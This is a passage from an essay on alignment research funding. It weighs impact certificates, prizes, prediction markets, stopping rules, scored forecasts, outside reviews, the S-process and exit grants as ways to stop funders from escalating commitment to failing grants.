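Investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects. All 12 came from applicants who had not received a direct grant in the same round, so most of the obviously good projects had already been funded. Interest was so low that Manifund recruited 24 people to invest small budgets provided by a donor, usually $500 each, and they helped to direct about $17,000. These recruits risked none of their own money, and any profits in the round could go only to charity, so they lacked much of the incentive that makes an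 outside investor's opinion informative. They did leave thoughtful comments, which project leaders seemed to value.

Manifund's *ACX Grants 2 Pitch to Retro Funders* gave the end of 2024 as the planned date for sending the buyers their material. In October 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* listed the year's new grants and added that Alexander had not yet got to the impact certificates. Investors in a venture fund at least know when the fund should end, while certificate holders have to wait for a buyer who may be busy or may disappear, as the Long-Term Future Fund since has.

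Manifund tried to shorten the wait in a fund for projects connected with Manifold. Between November 2023 and February 2024, evaluators made a monthly offer for each project. They valued only the work done so far, so holders who expected more progress refused every offer until the last month. The evaluators' comments were useful, but judging took a long time, fewer evaluators took part each month, and the final valuations came a month late.

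This fund also had an automated trader that would always buy or sell certificates at a quoted price. The prices were too high, perhaps because people who thought a project was overvalued could not bet against it unless they already owned part of it. An alignment market with the same rule could also overprice projects, because a research group's friends could buy its certificates while sceptics who owned none could not bet against them.

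After these rounds, Manifund had found no case where certificates led to better funding decisions. It still considers impact markets the best method known for coordinating philanthropy on a large scale. But by 2026 it had concluded that small trials weren't worth the complication, because good judges of early projects are scarce and organising buyers, investors and founders takes a lot of work. Manifund may be right about small trials, but a large market would need many more of those judges.

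A simpler version is still used in alignment funding. On Lightcone Commons, a funder can give someone a budget for urgent grants between rounds. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round also decides to fund it, the $10,000 goes back into their budget. If the round rejects the project, the money is not returned, although funders may refund part of it for near misses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a related system of early "speculation grants". Applicants must receive one to be guaranteed consideration in the fund's main round.

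This gives the first grantor a reason to care what others will think of the grant. But rounds are held every three months, and few alignment projects will have results by the next one. Repayment therefore mainly reflects whether a second group of evaluators likes the same proposal, and a grantor who wants their budget back may learn to choose what those evaluators like.

### Prizes and prediction markets

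A prize needs no certificates because the funder pays whoever produces the result. The funder can't escalate its commitment to failing work, since it pays nothing for failed attempts. The researchers carry the whole risk instead. They may accept that for a few weeks of work, but a group that costs $2 million a year would need someone to pay its salaries until it won.

Manifund's fund for Manifold projects was an unintended test of prizes. It paid $16,000 to 12 projects, and the best of them had received no money in advance. Manifund concluded that an ordinary prize would have worked just as well. Its essay competition with the newsletter ChinaTalk, which offered $6,000 for bold predictions about China, drew fewer entrants than the organisers had hoped, and most of the essays did not use the concrete predictions the organisers wanted. Researchers competing for an alignment prize might also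 misunderstand what the funder wants, at much greater expense.

Manifund also announced plans in 2024 to host a $45,000 prize for explaining the internal workings of Mixtral, an openly available AI model. The prize was inspired by the Vesuvius Challenge, which rewarded people for reading ancient scrolls burnt in a volcanic eruption. Understanding of Mixtral is much harder to verify than a reading of a scroll, which a scholar can check by seeing whether the letters form Greek words. A judge would therefore have to choose a narrower achievement, such as predicting how the model behaves after a particular change.

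In the discussion of Manifund's advice, Chen proposed that large philanthropic funders should mainly assess finished work and pay large prizes for it, while smaller investors take the early risks by buying shares in companies. His models include Frontier, through which the payments company Stripe and others promise to buy carbon removal, and Operation Warp Speed, the American government's programme for Covid vaccines. Both had something definite to buy, such as tonnes of carbon removed or doses of vaccine. The closest equivalent in alignment research would be a method that reduces a known failure, such as one of the ten that Anthropic's agents worked on, and that has been tested on benchmarks its inventors had never seen. Chen calls assessing finished work far from trivial and expects it to need teams of skilled grantmakers, whose scarcity is one of Manifund's reasons for wanting markets.

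A prediction market can price a project's prospects without funding the project. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if something happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a chance of about 30%. For the invented group, the contract might pay out if the method passes an outside test on a large model within two years. If the price fell from 30 cents to 9, the officer would have a visible reason to reconsider before the renewal date. Researchers who privately doubted the method could profit from their doubts without criticising a friend.

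One project in the 2023 trial, the study of long-run forecasts, tested something close to this. David Rhys-Bernard collected 25,000 forecasts from 1,400 people about the effects of seven randomised experiments. By some measures, expert forecasters did better than academics, mainly because their stated probabilities matched the results more closely. But forecasters greatly overestimated how strongly short-run results were related to long-run ones.

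These forecasts involved no trading, and none of this shows that people can forecast alignment research. Still, the last finding suggests that early prices for such research could be too high, because traders who see a method work on small models may overestimate its chance of working on large ones. Later measurements exposed this error in the experiments, but a contract on whether a theory of AI reasoning will ever matter might never pay out. Its price would then depend on what traders expected other traders to think.

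### What a later buyer would have to recognise

Paying for results works only as well as the payer can recognise them. Suppose a foundation promises $10 million if the invented group's method proves sound, and an investor is deciding whether to pay $2 million for the final year. The investor has learned privately that the method does not work. If the foundation's judges mistake an unsound method for a sound one only 10% of the time, the certificate is worth $1 million and the investor will stop. If they make that mistake 40% of the time, the certificate is worth $4 million, and the investor has good reason to pay for another year of research that they know has failed.

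Waiting should make the judges more accurate, since they can see what happened instead of guessing. But investors want more money if they have to wait longer, or they choose other projects. One reader of Astral Codex Ten's results argued that an early payment date steers investors towards work that shows results quickly, whatever its long-term value. In alignment research, that would favour training methods for known failures over theory. For some theory, no practical delay is long enough. A foundation that wanted to buy the credit for MIRI's Agent Foundations work in 2026 would have faced much the same disagreement that Open Philanthropy's reviewers faced in 2016.

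Another reader pointed out that a single buyer has to compensate investors for the risk that they misjudge its preferences, even though the buyer already knows them. Because Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the field's money, alignment investors would spend much of their effort guessing what it will like. They could worry less about one funder's taste if there were several buyers who judged the work differently.

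Certificates could also make researchers less candid than Soares was about MIRI's failed research. Founders in the 2023 trial often kept part of their own certificates (22% and 25% in two cases). If MIRI's staff had owned a quarter of a certificate that a foundation might buy for $20 million, his admission could have cost them $5 million.

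## Which rules and outside reviews can show that a grant has failed?

A foundation can also try to catch failing work without putting a price on it. Before paying, it can write down what would count as failure. It can have someone who did not choose the grant decide whether to renew it. It can also score its officers' forecasts, pay outsiders to review old grants, or share its decisions with other funders. Some of these measures produce new evidence. Others only make it harder for a funder to ignore the evidence it already has, so they achieve little when that evidence is weak.

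### Stopping rules

A stopping rule is a condition, written before the work starts, under which funding ends. *Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared several ways of getting decision-makers to respond to bad news about a project. One of the three that worked best was to set minimum targets in advance, on the understanding that missing them would lead to a change of policy. The other two were to make failure less threatening and to judge people on how they reached a decision instead of on how it turned out.

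This is weak support for a rule about real grants. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in a register of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat any part of the study. That attempt tested the effect of judging people on their reasoning and did not reproduce it. Targets also worked poorly in research on new product launches, where managers read the results as better than they were and a stopping rule they had chosen themselves did little to help. A rule from an informed outside source worked better. Choosing a good threshold is hard, especially for someone who hopes to continue.

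For the invented research group's next grant, a usable rule might be:

> By month 24 of the 36-month grant, an outside team will train 20 copies of a large model, each to pursue one of ten listed goals. The funded group will have two weeks to work out the goal of each copy from its internal workings. If the group gets fewer than eight right, the foundation will not renew funding for this method. The outside team may allow one retest, but only if the test itself went wrong.

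Someone guessing at random would get about two right, and would reach the pass mark of eight less than once in 2,000 attempts. A poor method that finds the right goal 25% of the time would pass about one time in ten. If a sound method could find it 60% of the time by that stage, it would fail only 2% of the time. Raising the pass mark to fourteen would end the funding of three out of four sound methods like this.

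The 60% threshold is the weak point in this rule. If a sound method needed four years to work on large models, the group using it would do as badly at month 24 as a group whose method will never work. The foundation should ask experts with no stake in the grant how well a sound method should work by then. If they can't agree even roughly, the threshold will be arbitrary.

The group could also pass without a sound method. Since it knows the ten goals, it can train its own copies to pursue them and build a program that detects the traces this training leaves. It might then get 18 out of 20 and still be unable to identify a goal that a model had acquired in any other way. The outside team could guard against this by training half of the copies with a secret method and scoring those separately. It could also ask a rival team to identify the goals just by questioning the copies. If the rivals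 do as well as the group, the group's method adds nothing to questioning.

Simpler measures, such as requiring three papers a year, are worse. Under that rule, a funder would drop a group that spent two years building tools and keep one that went on publishing about small models.

No comparable test exists for theoretical work, so the conditions tend to be as vague as those Open Philanthropy set for MIRI in 2016. A foundation can also waive its own rule, and sometimes it should, for example if the test has become obsolete. But it could require the officer to justify the waiver in writing to a colleague who had no part in the grant.

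### A different decision-maker

Staw and a colleague, Jerry Ross, advised companies to have one manager make the first decision on a project and another make the later ones. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this advice with 123 employees of an international engineering firm, all with managerial experience. The employees read a case, with no real money at stake, in which their division had set aside $100,000 to win a customer and had already spent $60,000. The customer now seemed likely to buy from a competitor. They could stop and lose the $60,000, or spend the other $40,000 for a 20% chance of breaking even. Continuing was the worse choice because its average loss was $80,000.

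Half of the participants read that they had approved the spending themselves, and half read that a predecessor had. In each group, some read that the person responsible had shown good judgement, and others read that the person's judgement had been poor.

| Who had approved the spending | Told the judgement was good | Told the judgement was poor |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 21 of 31 continued | 9 of 29 continued |
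| A predecessor | 11 of 28 continued | 15 of 30 continued |

Overall, 50% of those who had approved the spending continued, against 45% of those who had not, so having someone else make the later decision made little difference by itself. It seems to have helped only among participants who read that the original judgement was good. In that group, 68% of the original decision-makers continued, against 39% of the successors, but Barton and colleagues did not test that difference separately.

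Barton and colleagues concluded that a company should keep its original managers and present disappointing results to them in a negative light. That advice is risky for a foundation, because everyone in the experiment received accurate information, but a programme officer gathers much of the information about a grant, and one who expects blame has reason to leave out the worst of it.

The experiment may still apply to alignment funders. A funder that backs long shots tells its officers that most grants will fail and that a failed grant may have been a good decision. This is fair, but it resembles the reassurance that made the original decision-makers keep spending. If the parallel holds, such a funder would gain more from bringing in a new decision-maker than a funder that punishes failure would.

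A bank that has made a bad loan must decide when to admit that the borrower won't repay. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed banks over time to see how turnover among senior managers affected the recognition and write-off of problem loans. They concluded that new managers reduced the banks' commitment to those loans.

A new bank manager has another motive to report losses early, though, because they look like the predecessor's fault and make later years look better. A bank's troubles may also lead it both to replace its managers and to clean up its loans, without either change causing the other. And a borrower who stops paying gives any new manager clear evidence, while a new officer on an alignment grant would have the group's reports and the old officer's notes. If those are ambiguous, changing officers may achieve nothing.

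The previous officer also knows things that were never written in the notes. A foundation could keep that knowledge by having the previous officer present the evidence and answer questions while someone else decides. At a large funder, the main drawback is the extra time it takes. In a field with a few dozen grantmakers, the person who decides may also be a friend of the officer or the grantee.

The closure of the Long-Term Future Fund is a much larger change of decision-makers, since the fund had made more than 820 grants, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. The new fund's team could learn a lot by judging former grantees before reading the old managers' opinions of them.

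### Scored forecasts

When Coefficient Giving's officers recommend a grant, they can attach forecasts to it, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. After the deadline, the officer marks the forecast true or false. Prieto (2022) analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, when the funder was still called Open Philanthropy. By March 2022, its staff had made 2,850 forecasts. Of these, 1,345 were ready for scoring, and staff had marked 743 true or false. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a newer analysis.

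The forecasts were fairly well calibrated, meaning events happened about as often as predicted. The clearest exception was forecasts above 90%, of which only slightly more than half came true, but there were just eight of those.

Good calibration doesn't help much in choosing between grants. About half of the forecast events happened, so an officer who always said 50% would have been almost perfectly calibrated without identifying which grants would do well. The Brier score measures both calibration and the ability to tell which events will happen. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

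Open Philanthropy's average score was 0.217. A forecaster would get about that score by giving half of the events a 68% chance and the other half a 32% chance, if the events in each half happened at those rates. Untrained volunteers in their first year at the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, scored about 0.21, though on different questions. Prieto reports that grant staff usually made their forecasts in seconds or minutes, so more effort might improve the score.

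A more serious weakness of the scoring as a check on escalation is that the officer who made a forecast usually scores it too, often while preparing the case for renewal. An officer who wants to renew can count a half-finished milestone as met. Another 487 forecasts were overdue for scoring, many because staff were waiting for a renewal investigation.

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, has also reviewed the 660 forecasts it made about grants between 2021 and 2023, 198 of which had results when it checked. It considered its score reasonable but thought it still had a lot of work to do to make forecasting useful.

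Many of Prieto's example forecasts concern outputs, such as how many people a grantee will hire or how many countries it will work in. These forecasts can reveal a badly run organisation, but they rarely show that a research idea is wrong. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, but an officer who becomes attached to a grantee can make that forecast come true.

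Outputs such as papers may be weak evidence of impact. Suppose an officer gives an agenda a 30% chance of working and forecasts that the group will publish three papers this year. If a group with a sound agenda has a 90% chance of publishing three and a group with an unsound one has an 85% chance, then three papers raise the officer's estimate only to 31%. Now suppose the officer instead forecasts that the method will work on a large model by the end of the second year, with a 60% chance if the agenda is sound and 5% if it isn't. Failure would lower the estimate from 30% to 15%.

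Officers could therefore write down two probabilities for each forecast, one assuming the agenda works and one assuming it doesn't. If the two are nearly equal, the forecast is useless for judging the agenda. If they are far apart, the officer has decided how much the result should count before seeing it, which makes it harder to explain away later.

Forecasting a grant's final impact is harder. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) studied past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score, and the information needed to score even the precise ones could be hard to find. A forecast that a method will reduce the risk of catastrophe in the late 2030s would have both problems, and the foundation would probably have renewed the grant several times before anyone could score it.

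### Reviews by outsiders

A funder can also let outsiders review its past grants. In *Evaluation report*, Townsend (2023) describes how Giving What We Can, which advises donors, reviewed Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund. The reviewers spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation they evaluated that year, including planning and discussion. They saw some information on every grant the fund had made, and nearly complete reasoning for several of them. They saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded.

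This was enough to check that Longview had a sensible procedure, and Giving What We Can recommended the fund. But it could not show whether Longview keeps funding failing work, which would require comparing many renewals and refusals with what Longview knew at the time. Townsend also notes that experts often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm.

The reviewers were not fully independent either. Giving What We Can had started the fund and written its publicity, and it shared a legal entity with the organisation it was reviewing. It disclosed these conflicts and gave up the publicity work partway through the review.

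Finding a suitable person to do such a review is probably harder than paying for it. At an assumed $1,000 a day, a 40-day review of the invented group would cost $40,000, less than 1% of a three-year renewal. But the reviewer would have to understand the method, have no friends in the group and not be hoping for a grant from the same foundation. Even a good panel may not settle the matter, as Open Philanthropy found with MIRI in 2016.

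It is also unclear who would publish a negative review. Giving What We Can could not share details of individual grants, and Sempere kept most of his ratings of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees private. Grantees have good reason to resist publication, because a poor rating could hurt a small group's chances with every other funder.

A private review avoids most of this harm, but outsiders then can't tell whether the foundation acted on it. Without naming any group, a foundation could publish how many grants the reviewers judged to have failed and how many of those it later renewed. The second number would come closer to measuring escalation than anything alignment funders publish now.

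A project may continue even after reviewers publicly call it a mistake. *Early termination of failing projects* (Meyer, 2012) describes a new metro line in Amsterdam whose estimated cost had more than doubled by 2009. A committee found that the city council should never have approved the line, yet the project continued. The council may have been right to continue, since finishing a project can be worthwhile even if starting it was a mistake. A grant reviewer should therefore assess whether the next three years of work are worth funding, as well as whether the last three were.

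### Several funders and the S-process

Several funders who investigate a group separately could notice things that a single funder would miss. The S-process, used by the Survival and Flourishing Fund and now Lightcone Commons, is the field's most elaborate attempt at this. Oliver Habryka, who built it and runs Lightcone Commons, told Chen in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that once the evaluators have valued the applications, software simulates which grants each evaluator would make with a given amount of money. The funders then divide their money among the evaluators.

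Lightcone Commons doesn't ask funders to commit money in advance. Funders decide last, when they can see what another $1 million would pay for, and they can still give less or nothing if they find the evaluators' reasoning poor.

Comparing current grantees with new applicants in each round may also help show that a grant has failed. According to Meyer, companies that manage a portfolio of projects typically end weak ones when they compare new proposals with projects already under way, although few companies follow this model exactly.

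But the S-process doesn't let sceptics veto a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* (2021) explains that the design favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over those that excite everyone. This suits long shots, but it can keep failed work going. If six evaluators judge a failed project independently, and each has a 20% chance of being wrongly excited by it, there is a 74% chance that at least one will want to fund it.

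The size of the grant may therefore be more informative than whether the project got one. If five of the six evaluators lose interest, the project depends on the budget of the remaining one, who would have to give up other grants to replace the missing money.

The evaluators aren't fully independent. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critical post by a recent recommender, mentions that they can see one another's notes. They also adjust their valuations after talking to each other, according to *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*. Discussion can spread a confident person's mistake as easily as the news that a method has failed. If evaluators recorded their valuations before reading anyone else's, funders could see how much of the agreement came from separate judgement.

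The two platforms also share people. Zvi has taken part in the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times and is an evaluator in Lightcone Commons' first round. Habryka has worked on both, and on the Long-Term Future Fund. If a group applies to several of these funders, the same person may review it more than once, and the second review adds little information.

The evaluators also have little time to look for failure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round gave them a nominal 30 hours to review more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each, though Zvi sometimes spends several times as long. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators skip applications outside their own areas, which should make each judgement better informed but leaves fewer people to notice mistakes.

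Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the money they recommend. An evaluator who directs $2 million earns $40,000 whichever projects receive it, so the fee doesn't favour old grantees over new ones. But evaluators earn nothing for advising a funder to keep the money, which may be the best advice when a weak project is up for renewal and there is no good alternative. The first recommendations are due around 23 October 2026, so it is too early to know how returning grantees fare on the platform.

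### Exit grants

An officer who has recognised a failure may still hesitate to end a dozen people's jobs. An exit grant makes that decision easier. For the invented group, a final year of funding would cost $2 million, compared with $6 million for a three-year renewal.

Giving every failed group a $2 million exit grant would save the foundation money only if its officers would otherwise renew more than a third of failed grants of this size. If they would renew half, for example, renewals would cost an average of $3 million per failed grant.

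Experiments on making failure less threatening have had mixed results. Simonson and Staw found that it reduced escalation. In Barton and colleagues' study, praising people for their first decision made continuing seem less risky to them, and more of them continued. An exit grant may avoid this problem because it makes stopping less painful without making the research look more promising, but none of these experiments tested exit grants.

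A final year of funding also limits the harm if the officer is wrong to end the grant, since another funder has time to take over. In return, the foundation can ask for a written account of what the group tried and why it failed, while the people who know are still there. Other funders could use that account when a new group proposes the same approach. A group that has already lost its renewal has less reason to flatter the foundation, although it may still want a good reference.

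### Which measures add evidence

| Measure | Does it supply new evidence about the research? |
|---|---|
| Stopping rule based on an outside test | Yes, if experts accept the test |
| Stopping rule based on the group's own reports | No, but it makes bad reports harder to excuse |
| New decision-maker | Rarely, since the newcomer starts from the same reports |
| Scored forecasts | Mostly about the officer's judgement |
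| Outside review | Yes, if the reviewer examines the research and not just the paperwork |
| Several funders | Yes, if they investigate separately |
| Exit grant | Only if the group gives a candid final account |

A firm rule or a successor can help when a biased officer has good evidence, but an unbiased officer with weak evidence needs a test. In the earlier calculation, an unbiased officer stopped only after thirteen disappointing reports. Because the reports were weak evidence, neither a successor who read them correctly nor a rule based on them would have justified stopping much sooner. The test of 20 model copies could end the same grant after two years.

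The foundation has to rely on outside reviewers and other funders to judge theory that no one can test, and they may disagree as much as MIRI's reviewers did. It can still limit its spending while they disagree, for instance by refusing to increase a grant until someone outside the group makes a stronger case for it. That limit wouldn't show that the research had failed, but it would have applied to Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to MIRI.
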